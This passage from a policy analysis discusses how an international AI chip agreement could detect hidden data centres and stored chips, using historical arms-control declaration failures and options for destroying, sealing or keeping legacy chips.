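Scher and colleagues sound more confident, and think intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Scher and colleagues make this estimate while discussing how to consolidate existing chips, and most existing data centres are undisguised commercial buildings. They think large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may start building them. They also concede that consolidation may not give enough assurance if a state undermines its own search.

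Baker and colleagues at RAND treat satellite images as a less robust supplement to their six main approaches. Three of the six rely on security features in chips or on devices attached to them, and nobody can attach a device to a legacy chip they have not found. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three unclear. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, the Oxford proposal by Harack and colleagues includes satellites, overflights, power monitoring, whistleblower protection and interviews. Koopmanschap and Barten criticise the eight proposals for not assessing whether such measures still work on smaller sites. This criticism is a little unfair to the MIRI draft, which rates eleven methods at six sizes, though the draft gives little evidence for its ratings.

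No one appears to have published an estimate of how long a covert data centre could stay hidden. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* calls data centres "costly to conceal" but gives no duration. Under the MIRI draft's timetable, authorities would be monitoring sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. These are targets for registering clusters, most of whose owners would be cooperating. By the draft's arithmetic, 1,000 hidden chips could finish a banned run in about 12 days, so a search that took months might find them only after the run had finished.

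The most detailed study of a single hiding place is *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). It considers 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, in 75 to 100 pods at a depth of 35 metres, where existing underwater data centres sit. In open water with a normal current, the pods' heat would change the surface temperature by less than it varies naturally. An underwater microphone would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of the pods' electrical transformers, which usually means inside the host country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations also hum at the same pitch.

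The construction would be much easier to notice. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site needs. Repairs would also keep bringing ships back. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped unexpectedly 419 times from all causes. Common faults in such clusters need a person to reseat a connector or clean a cable.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely use a mine or an ordinary industrial building to hide undeclared chips. The industrial building is the easiest of these to set up unnoticed, because its deliveries and staff look normal, but it may be easier to find later. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery in a mine. However, they have to be close to the site, so they are more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding a new one, and dampers under the machinery could defeat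 them.

### Chips in storage

A chip in storage draws no power, needs no cooling and sends no network traffic. The physical methods above depend on a running site, or at least a building fitted out as one.

Stored chips also take up little room. Ten thousand H100s, in 1,250 servers, weigh about 160 tonnes without packaging and would fit in about fifteen shipping containers. So a container that could house 100 working chips could hold several hundred in boxes, and a state could keep 10,000 in a modest warehouse.

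Undeclared chips become easier to find once a state starts using them, because they need a building with enough power and cooling. xAI said in 2024 that it had turned an empty factory in Memphis into a 100,000-chip data centre in 122 days. Other governments would probably have weeks or months of warning of a project that size. However, a state could prepare a building in advance and call it an ordinary data centre. A site with 1,000 chips would need only a megawatt, which would not stand out before or after the chips were installed.

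Before then, searchers depend on purchase records and on people who packed, moved or guarded the boxes. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from their owners, including broken ones at a lower price, which can bring out some privately held chips. They also suggest sting operations, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Neither method would do much to find chips that the government itself has hidden.

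### Whistleblowers

The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report hidden chips or false declarations in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. It would void any non-disclosure agreement that prevented such reports, ban retaliation, and oblige the parties to offer asylum and safe passage. People could report to the inspection agency confidentially or anonymously. Scher and colleagues point out that the nuclear treaty system has no equivalent, so informants there depend on whatever protection their own country's law gives them.

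The ban on retaliation works only if the government that the whistleblower has just exposed obeys it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and took him back to Israel, where he spent 18 years in prison. An insider would probably value asylum for himself and his family more than a promise from his own government.

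A treaty could also pay for information about undeclared chips. Scher proposes copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body might have no penalties to share, so its members would need to finance the rewards. Scher and colleagues also raise the concern that governments may object to a program that pays their citizens to betray them.

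The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each insider has a 1% chance of reporting in any year. The chance that at least one of 200 insiders reports within a year is then

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With 20 insiders, the chance that the secret gets out in a given year falls to 18%, and it has a slightly better than even chance of lasting three years. These figures are only illustrative. A state would pick loyal people and tell most of them very little, so a warehouse guard might not know what was in the boxes, and an engineer might assume that someone had declared the site.

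Koopmanschap and Barten expect information to become scarce as sites shrink, because small sites employ fewer people. This is a reason to doubt the MIRI draft's rating of whistleblowers as very useful to foreign verifiers at every size from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. Scher and colleagues have one good counterargument, that governments would probably sign such a treaty only if many people already feared advanced AI, and some of those people might work at the hidden site.

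### Interviews and intelligence

Inspectors could interview AI researchers, and the electricians and refrigeration engineers who fit out data centres, without waiting for someone to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that the interviewee's home government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but people are unlikely to report their government in front of one of its officials. He also mentions lie detectors, which the CIA and the NSA use on their own staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

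Intelligence agencies can look for hiring, chip rentals and unusual payments. They can also recruit informants and intercept communications. Intercepting data traffic from training is difficult, because most of a cluster's traffic stays inside the building and the operator can disconnect the site from the internet. Agencies may also have sources that no public study can assess.

Arms control treaties often protect this kind of spying from a distance. The MIRI draft likewise forbids states to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensors, or to deliberately conceal things to obstruct them. A state that draped camouflage over its cooling towers would violate this rule whatever was underneath. Proving intent would be harder if the state had simply put a roof over them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses against interference and seven against concealment in their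 treaty data, all in treaties between two states. But treaties among many countries can contain them too. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty forbids interference, as Scher and colleagues note, and the CFE Treaty bars both interference and concealment.

### Challenge inspections

Suspecting that a country has undeclared chips is of limited use unless inspectors can visit the suspected site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state may not refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

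The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It may then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter, but within 12 hours of their landing it must start recording the vehicles that leave. The state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms the inspectors see, but it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying.

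No member has ever used this right, as Scher notes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say the reason is political, since states hesitate to accuse a country backed by a great power. An accuser may also have to reveal how it got its information, and it is embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. In 1993, before the convention was in force, the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. China demanded an apology, and the United States refused. A false accusation about a data centre could lead to a similar dispute.

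The convention's timing would be too slow for chips. A state could remove 10,000 H100s by lorry in a day, before anyone started recording vehicles. It could not remove 10 megawatts of cooling equipment as quickly, so inspectors might still have good evidence of what had been there, but they would learn almost nothing from an empty warehouse.

The MIRI draft shortens the wait to 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for an inspection, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site during that time. But it reverses the convention's voting rule by requiring the council to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The accused state would also learn of the suspicion during the council's discussion, before the 24 hours began. This is a serious weakness, because these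 are the two countries whose hidden chips matter most. Copying the convention's rule would not be a simple fix. In a council of two, a single objection would fall short of the three-quarters needed to block an inspection, so the inspection would always go ahead. That may be the better outcome, though both governments would probably resist it.

Alternatively, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve search warrants. The judge could assess the intelligence in private, so the accuser would not have to show it to the accused.

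The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. That may be enough to follow up strong tips, but it is far too few to check every unexplained 10-megawatt load.

### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global monitoring network that would collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns, and measurements that companies volunteer. An anomaly in the data would automatically give inspectors the right to visit, so no government would have to accuse another. They leave open how to set the triggers for inspection.

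Setting the thresholds that trigger inspections would be hard. If each of the 137 American cryptocurrency mines set off one false alarm, inspectors limited to 20 visits a year would need almost seven years to visit them all. A higher threshold would produce fewer alarms, but a state that knew it could keep each site just below it. If the parties kept the threshold secret, the accused state could not check that an alarm was genuine.

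A bigger problem is that much of the electricity data would come from the country under suspicion, which could alter it or run the hidden site on its own generators. A secret cluster would have no cloud customers whose activity could reveal it, and stored chips would produce no anomaly. Triggers would probably work best against companies and careless officials, and worst against a government that had planned its evasion around the rules.

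Governments may also refuse to let a formula decide who gets inspected. The nuclear test ban treaty, whose monitoring network is one of the models for this proposal, has 337 planned facilities to detect explosions and sample the air, but an inspection would still need the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council. An AI agreement could make inspections less automatic by requiring a request for an explanation when an anomaly appears, and allowing a visit if the answer did not fit the data.

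## What earlier treaty declarations missed

Governments have declared weapons and weapon materials to foreign inspectors for decades, and several of these declarations were incomplete. Some omissions were discovered within a day and others only after years, and inspectors are still working on one from 2013. Each has a fairly close equivalent for AI chips.

### Missiles that allies held

*The SS-23 Issue* (1990), by Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, says the Soviet Union declared 200 SS-23s when it signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and 239 when the treaty took effect six months later. The SS-23 was a mobile missile of a type the treaty banned. American inspectors visited the declared sites in the summer of 1988, and their results generally confirmed the Soviet data, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*. In October 1989 the Soviet Union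 reported that it had destroyed all of its SS-23s.

On 23 February 1990, the US administration told Congress that all 957 Soviet shorter-range missiles were gone. Within days the East German press revealed that East Germany had up to 24 SS-23s, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria then admitted having them too. The Soviet Union had given 24 to each of the three countries, 72 in all, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997).

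The declaration therefore missed 72 of at least 311 missiles, or nearly a quarter. After the Soviet Union destroyed its own 239, only those 72 were left.

The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union. Richter recounts that the Soviet Union wanted to include more countries so that West Germany would have to scrap its Pershing IA missiles, but the United States insisted on a two-party agreement to keep control of strategic questions. West Germany instead publicly promised to give up the missiles. Nobody asked East Germany for a matching promise because American officials did not know it had anything to give up.

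Soviet officials said they had broken no rule, because the transfers came before the signing and the three allies were not parties. The United States replied that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. The Soviet defence depended on the date of the transfer, and sources disagree about it. The Arms Control Association puts it two years before the signing, and the broadcaster RFE/RL says "probably in 1986". The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the missiles moved in 1984 and 1985 and that East Germany became their owner later. Hyde doubted that American intelligence could ever confirm the date from old evidence, because it had never suspected the transfer.

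The United States also had no good estimate of how many SS-23s there should be. In 1988 the Pentagon published a figure of "over 75", so a Soviet declaration of 200 looked generous. In July 1988, American inspectors visited the plant in Kazakhstan that had built the SS-23 and confirmed that production had stopped. A record of how many missiles the plant had made would have been more useful, but the parties declared only the missiles they held.

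It took until 2002 to eliminate all 72 missiles. East Germany's were eliminated in 1991 and the Czech ones in 1996. Bulgaria and Slovakia kept theirs longer, citing costs, the environment and national security. When the American official John Holum congratulated Slovakia on destroying its missiles, he acknowledged that it had no legal duty to do so, in remarks reproduced by the Acronym Institute.

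A state could likewise ship 200,000 H100s to a friendly government two years before signing an agreement, then truthfully declare the million it has left. Inspectors would find every declared chip. Meanwhile, the friendly government could let the state's engineers use the other 200,000 over the internet, and those chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. Moscow could not have used East Germany's missiles remotely like this, because East Germany would have had to fire them.

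Chips leave better records than SS-23s did. Their makers keep serial numbers, and a shipment that size would probably appear in the customs data of both countries. But if the state made the chips itself, it would control the serial number records and its own customs data, and a friendly government might control the other country's customs data.

### Moved or reassigned before the count

On 18 November 1990, the day before 22 countries signed the CFE Treaty, their representatives exchanged books of military data in Vienna. Within days, several Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had understated its forces. The treaty covered only equipment west of the Ural Mountains, and Soviet holdings there had fallen by more than half since the Soviet Union first gave figures to the negotiators. The third column comes from the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union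 of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991).

| Category | Soviet holdings west of the Urals, July 1988 | Declared, November 1990 | Moved beyond the Urals, 1989–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 16,400 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 13,828 | 25,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 15,900 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 57,300 |

The move was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty, and Soviet officials had disclosed it. The chief of the Soviet General Staff described many of the transfers at a Pentagon press conference in early October, and the Soviet foreign minister sent the US Secretary of State the numbers on 13 October, according to the inspection agency's history at FAS.

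American officials nevertheless told President Bush that the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items short. By January 1991, new intelligence estimates had cut the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000, according to the next part of the same history, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The first estimate was about ten times too high, even though it concerned tanks and guns, which satellites had photographed for decades. Current estimates of smuggled AI chips differ by a factor of more than five, so a government could easily make a similar mistake and accuse an honest state.

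The transfers also reduced inspections. While countries were cutting their forces, the treaty set the number of inspections each year at 10% of a country's "objects of verification", meaning units or depots that held listed equipment. American officials had expected more than 1,900 of these in the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), and a Soviet ambassador had spoken of 1,600 that October. The Soviet declaration listed fewer than 1,000. With 1,900 objects there would have been 190 inspections a year, compared with 100 for 1,000 objects. A chip agreement that based inspections on the number of declared sites would have the same weakness, because a state could halve its inspections by merging its clusters into half as many buildings. Basing inspections partly on the number of chips would be safer.

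The other Soviet manoeuvre, which caused more trouble, was to reclassify equipment so that it dropped out of the count without leaving its base. The Soviet command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and set up a new coastal defence force with its own tanks and guns. Together these held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces, and Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty did not cover naval forces. They also classed about 1,700 armoured vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the nuclear missiles, as internal security equipment.

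The other 21 signatories rejected this reading. The American negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister that the United States would accept it "over my dead body". The Soviet Union repeated its position in corrected data on 14 February 1991. The same day, Secretary of State James Baker said Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

The two sides settled in June 1991. In the legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow kept the equipment in its naval units but promised to cut an equal number of items elsewhere and to accept challenge inspections of the naval units. Neither side had to admit that it had misread the treaty. American lawyers noticed that half of 933 tanks was 466.5, and Soviet negotiators agreed to destroy 467.

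The statement also closed the loophole for the future by counting listed equipment on land west of the Urals "irrespective of assignment", unless the treaty or an associated document made a specific exception. The US government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, calls this clause in many ways the most important in the document.

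The Soviet Union gave only a political pledge about the equipment it had moved beyond the Urals. By the end of 1995, it would destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces, about a quarter of what it had moved. Other states had no right to inspect the work. The Soviet Union promised only "sufficient visible evidence", which in practice meant leaving the results where satellites could see them.

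Russia inherited the pledge and moved slowly. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general asked for three more years, citing the expense, and said weather and neglect had already made the equipment useless, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*. In 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000, under which Russia would leave the tanks' hatches and engine covers open to the weather and invite experts to look at them before scrapping. Russia announced that it had finished destroying the tanks in June 2003, and NATO confirmed it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks*. The binding promise to cut 3,738 items had a fixed timetable and inspection rights, at least for the half to be cut west of the Urals, while the looser pledge covered almost four times as many items and ran more than seven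 years late.

Chips would be easier than tanks to move outside the area a treaty covers, but a state might not need to move them far. Under the MIRI draft's threshold, it could split 50,000 H100s into 3,125 groups of 16 before the agreement took effect. If the groups stayed apart and unconnected, none would have to appear on the register. The state could also hand a cluster to its intelligence service and claim a national security exemption, as the Soviet command handed tanks to the navy.

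### Stocks that owners forgot or held back

Albania was one of the first members of the Chemical Weapons Convention and initially declared no chemical weapons. In 2003 it told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, that it had about 16 tonnes of chemical agent, mostly mustard, in a bunker in the hills near Tirana. The communist government had acquired it in the 1970s, and the officials who later signed the convention appear not to have known about it. Albania destroyed the stock by 2007.

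AI chips are newer, and companies track expensive equipment better than communist Albania tracked its chemical weapons. But a bankrupt start-up's servers can sit for years in a rented storeroom, and a university may keep an old cluster in a basement after the professor who bought it has left. Each of these stocks would usually be small, but if together they held 0.5% of a million chips, that would be 5,000 chips, five times as many as a banned run needs.

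Libya's omission was probably deliberate. Libya joined the convention in 2004, after Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes, and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard and more than 3,000 empty bombs. OPCW inspectors verified the declared stock and began watching its destruction. In November 2011, weeks after rebels killed Gaddafi, the new government declared several hundred mustard-filled artillery shells that his government had left out. Inspectors confirmed the shells in January 2012.

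The Libyan case suggests that a state's motives are not a reliable guide to whether its declaration is complete. Gaddafi kept a few hundred shells even though he had invited the inspectors in, wanted sanctions lifted and had little military use for the shells. A government that joined a chip agreement for good reasons might likewise let one ministry keep an undeclared reserve.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and foreign contractors and Syrian workers had destroyed all of it by January 2016. In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons held the Syrian government responsible.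 Either the declaration had left out some sarin or Syria had made more.

The OPCW had already doubted the declaration. In 2014 it set up a team to review it with Syrian officials, interview staff and take samples. The team found traces of agents and ingredients at sites where Syria had declared none. Syria usually answered with a new explanation or an amendment. It amended the declaration at least 17 times, once to add a plant for making the poison ricin. By the end of 2024 the team had raised 26 issues, and 19 were still open.

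The breakthrough came from outside the treaty, when rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and his inspectors began visiting sites that Assad's government had never declared. The OPCW has said that more than 100 sites may need inspecting, compared with the roughly 40 that Syria declared in 2013. The new authorities want to cooperate, but they did not run the programme and may not have its records. Israeli air strikes on suspected chemical sites in the days after Assad fell may also have destroyed evidence.

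Chips leave behind no good equivalent of the samples that kept the OPCW investigating Syria's declaration. Nerve agents break down into chemicals that stay on concrete for years, so laboratory tests can show that a room once held sarin. Servers that have been removed leave bolt holes, thick power cables and perhaps a cooling loop, which show that someone ran computers there but not which kind. Inspectors who suspect that a state has removed undeclared chips would depend more on logs and staff than the OPCW did.

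### Destroyed without witnesses

After the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles within 15 days, and to let inspectors supervise their destruction. Iraq declared about fifty missiles, some chemical weapons and no biological programme. That summer, it secretly destroyed many of the weapons it had not declared.

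Iraq admitted part of this in March 1992, when it disclosed another 89 missiles and said it had already destroyed most of them. The inspectors then had to verify destruction they had not seen. They dug up fragments of the destroyed engines, compared them with delivery records, and eventually accounted for 817 of 819 missiles. They could do this because the Soviet Union had supplied the missiles and could say how many it had delivered.

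Iraq's biological programme was much harder to verify. Iraq denied it until 1995, when inspectors confronted it with evidence that it had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. Iraq then admitted making anthrax and other agents, and said it had poured them away in 1991. It had few records of the disposal, and nobody could measure how much liquid had soaked into the ground years earlier.

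American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that it had probably destroyed its undeclared weapons stocks in 1991, as it had claimed. By then, the missing proof had helped to justify a war. The Iraqi government had given inspectors many other reasons to distrust it, but the same claim from a more trusted state would have been just as hard to confirm.

South Africa also destroyed its weapons without witnesses, but inspectors were able to confirm it. It built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then declared its enriched uranium to the IAEA without mentioning that some of it had been in bombs. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993, after officials had shredded most of the design documents.

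The IAEA had to check whether South Africa had declared all of its highly enriched uranium. Its inspectors used the daily operating records of the enrichment plant, which had run from the late 1970s to 1990, to calculate how much it could have made. Their first estimate did not match the declaration well. They refined the calculation, partly by working out how much uranium-235 had ended up in the waste, and concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with the records. The government let the inspectors visit places they asked to see and talk to people who had built the bombs.

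South Africa had two advantages over Iraq. It had kept the plant's records, though it destroyed the bomb designs, and the uranium still existed, so inspectors could measure it. A state that scrapped chips before an agreement would have only the records. If it claimed to have shredded 10,000 H100s last year, its electricity bills could show that a data centre's load fell by about 13 megawatts when it said, and its job logs could show that those chips stopped running jobs at the same time. But the records would look the same if the chips had been moved elsewhere. One remedy, drawn from the case of the Iraqi missile engines, is to keep the broken boards so that inspectors can compare their serial numbers with the maker's sales file. Governments could agree to do this early in the talks, since companies will keep scrapping old chips during negotiations.

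### Built after the inspectors had left

The INF Treaty had no end date, but its on-site inspections ended on 31 May 2001, thirteen years after it took effect. After that, the parties could call meetings about compliance, but could check each other only through their own intelligence.

Russia began secretly developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s, according to a 2018 assessment by the US Director of National Intelligence, Dan Coats, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Coats said that Russia designed its flight tests to disguise the missile. It first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than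 500 kilometres, which was also allowed. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

American intelligence noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress about it in late 2011, raised it with Russia in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016. Russia denied any violation throughout. After the United States published the missile's designation in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said its range was less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's canister, and American officials replied that displaying it proved nothing about the missile's range. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

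A longer inspection period probably would not have caught the 9M729. The short-notice visits covered sites on the 1987 lists and, after 1991, only confirmed that those sites were still closed. The permanent teams watched two factories that had worked on ballistic missiles, so inspectors could have missed a cruise missile built at a different plant. Continued inspections might still have helped settle the argument after the accusation, since by 2014, Richter notes, the two sides had no jointly collected data to draw on.

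As with the tests, chip makers could get around a limit by developing separately legal products that are later combined. One firm might sell a processor that falls just under the limit for each chip and describe it as a part for gaming or industrial machines. Another might develop very fast connections for ordinary servers. A few thousand of the processors joined by those connections could train a large model. Rules that count total capacity, such as those in the MIRI draft, deal with this better than a list of chip names, provided that someone notices when an operator joins the parts.

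Inspectors could settle a dispute about a chip much faster than they could settle the missile dispute, because they can run the chip and measure its speed. Detecting a possible violation would be harder, because satellites and radars can track a missile's range tests, while an engineer can test a new chip indoors. Delay matters too, because the United States took six years to go from suspicion to public accusation in the missile case, and a banned training run could be over in weeks.

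### What could have caught each omission

The cases differ mainly in how the items escaped the count, and each way out calls for a different rule.

| How the items escaped | Case | Who revealed it, and how long after the declaration or first breach | Chip rule that might catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ally held them | SS-23 | East German press, over two years | Declare past transfers abroad |
| The owner moved them before the start date | Soviet equipment beyond the Urals | Soviet officials, before the declaration | Count from an earlier date |
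| The owner reclassified them | Soviet naval and rocket units | The declaration itself, at once | Count every chip, whoever holds it |
| The owner forgot them | Albania | Its own government, about six years | Search storerooms at home, with no penalty for finds |
| The owner held them back | Libya, Syria | New governments and OPCW samples, from months to over a decade | Protect informants, inspect undeclared sites |
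| The owner destroyed them without witnesses | Iraq, South Africa | The owners, from eleven months to four years | Keep remains and records until inspectors come |
| The owner built them later | 9M729 | American intelligence, several years | Watch factories for as long as the agreement lasts |

The rules in the first two rows have a precedent. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention must declare whether they have transferred or received chemical weapons since 1 January 1946. If the INF Treaty had contained a similar clause, the Soviet Union would have had to either reveal the 72 missiles or lie in a formal declaration. If it had lied, it could not have argued that it had broken no rule. For chips, the period could be much shorter. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020, and most of the computing power in service today comes from newer chips, so a list of exports since 2020 would cover nearly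 all the chips that matter.

An earlier counting date would stop a state from gaining by moving chips, because they would still count against its limit or the state would have to explain where they went. It would not bring chips back from a country that never joins. Governments would probably accept such a date only if it fell after the talks became public, and by then some owners would already have acted.

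Counting every chip regardless of who holds it is the easiest of these rules to write, and the Soviet dispute shows why it has to be in the text before the first data exchange. Resolving that dispute took seven months and a direct appeal from Bush to Gorbachev, over a point the other 21 signatories had thought was settled.

A drafter has to encourage states to report forgotten stocks without excusing those that withhold them. If a treaty punishes every late declaration, an official who finds 2,000 chips in a storeroom has a reason to keep quiet or have them destroyed, as Iraq did with its missiles. If it forgives every late declaration, a state can admit only what inspectors have already found, as Syria did. A workable rule might forgive late declarations made before anyone asks about the chips, and treat those made after an inspector asks as possible violations, requiring the state to explain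 how it missed the chips. Inspectors would need to keep their suspicions to themselves until they asked, which is difficult in a council where the suspected state has a seat.

None of these rules would have done much against Gaddafi or Assad, who intended to keep what they hid. The Libyan shells, the undeclared Syrian sites and the East German missiles all became known after the governments that hid them had lost power. Inspectors did contribute. The OPCW's samples kept the Syrian questions open for ten years, and the case of the Iraqi growth medium shows that suppliers' records can force a government still in power to admit what it hid. But a chip agreement between two stable governments can't rely on either one losing power to reveal hidden chips.

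The record probably understates how much declarations have missed, because it contains only the omissions that somebody found. If Assad had stayed in power, Syria's declaration would still be in dispute over 19 open questions. The East German missiles might also have stayed secret. The record is biased in the other direction too, because nobody can list the weapons that governments declared for fear that inspectors would find them.

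## Choosing which chips to destroy, store or keep

Once inspectors have a chip count they mostly trust, the parties have to decide what to do with the chips. Legacy chips can't enforce any rules by themselves, so the parties have five options: keep them running under inspection, switch them off and seal them, refit them with controls, swap them for newer chips, or destroy them. The options differ in cost, in whether they can be undone, and in how long a state that quit the agreement would need to start a forbidden training run, which arms control experts call breakout time.

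### What each option involves

Scher and colleagues would keep most existing chips running. Owners could still use them to run existing models (inference) and for training below the draft's limits. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where it is, under private ownership, once it had seals and other security equipment. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers do.

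Somebody then has to make sure that these chips aren't training a large model. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, Scher (2025) describes a way to make such training hard without reading anybody's data. Engineers would divide a site into pods of perhaps 64 chips and slow down the connections between pods. This would make a large training run very inefficient, because each pod works on different data and all the pods exchange updates after every step. Pods that only answer users' questions have little to exchange. Scher says the limit might stop working if people got better at training over slow connections.

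Koopmanschap and Barten treat switching off as the fallback for any chip whose use inspectors can't verify. The owner loses the income, and the chip loses value while idle. A state that later changes its mind could also use the sealed chips again. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed about 13,000 of its 19,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and stored them under IAEA monitoring. American officials thought the deal as a whole had lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, partly with machines from storage. By 2022, American officials were describing Iran's breakout time in weeks.

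Refitting old chips with secure on-chip controls would let them stay in service with fewer inspectors. Scher and colleagues think this could take one to two years for chips that inspectors already track. In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that such controls were at least two years away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none yet met the standard needed for governance, so a treaty can't rely on refitting yet.

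A trade-in scheme would give owners new chips, registered since manufacture, in return for old ones. In 2009, the United States ran a similar scheme for cars, which paid people $3,500 to $4,500 to replace an old car with a more efficient one and required dealers to wreck the old engine. A chip scheme would also need to require that the old chips be destroyed, since otherwise they would end up with someone else.

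The parties would also have to agree on an exchange rate between old and new chips. About 5,000 B200s match the arithmetic speed of 40,000 A100s. They draw about 5 megawatts instead of 16, but have only half the total memory bandwidth, so an owner who made that trade could serve fewer users with a large model and would reasonably ask for more than 5,000.

Destruction is the easiest outcome to verify if nobody can repair or resell what is left. Inspectors have to watch it only once, while they have to monitor a sealed or running chip for as long as the agreement lasts. But if the agreement collapses, neither the owner nor the people who used the services it ran can get the chip back.

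| Option | Main cost | Can a state undo it? | What remains for breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep in use under monitoring | inspectors, forgone training | yes, at once | all the chips, within hours |
| Power off and seal | lost income, storage | yes, until the chips are obsolete | all the chips, within days or weeks if the site is intact |
| Refit with controls | engineering that nobody has finished | probably, with effort | whatever the state can unlock |
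| Trade in | new chips | no, but it keeps the capacity | the new chips |
| Destroy | the chips and the services they ran | no | hidden chips and new production |

### What a given number of chips can do

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. This is half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and twice the rate behind the earlier figure of 23 days for 1,000 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The time a run takes is then

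days = total FLOP / (number of chips × 10¹⁵ × 86,400)

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days |

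The shortest times are unrealistic, because large runs lose time to faults and nobody can put a million chips to work on one job instantly. A run would take even longer if a state had spread its chips over several hidden sites.

Frontier developers already train far above the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that training gpt-oss-120B, OpenAI's open model from August 2025, took about 5×10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI has estimated about 5×10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025. Developers rarely publish these numbers, and the largest runs of 2026 are probably bigger. A state with 10,000 hidden H100s could repeat the gpt-oss-120B run in six days and the Grok 4 run in about 19 months. With 100,000, it could repeat the Grok 4 run in two months.

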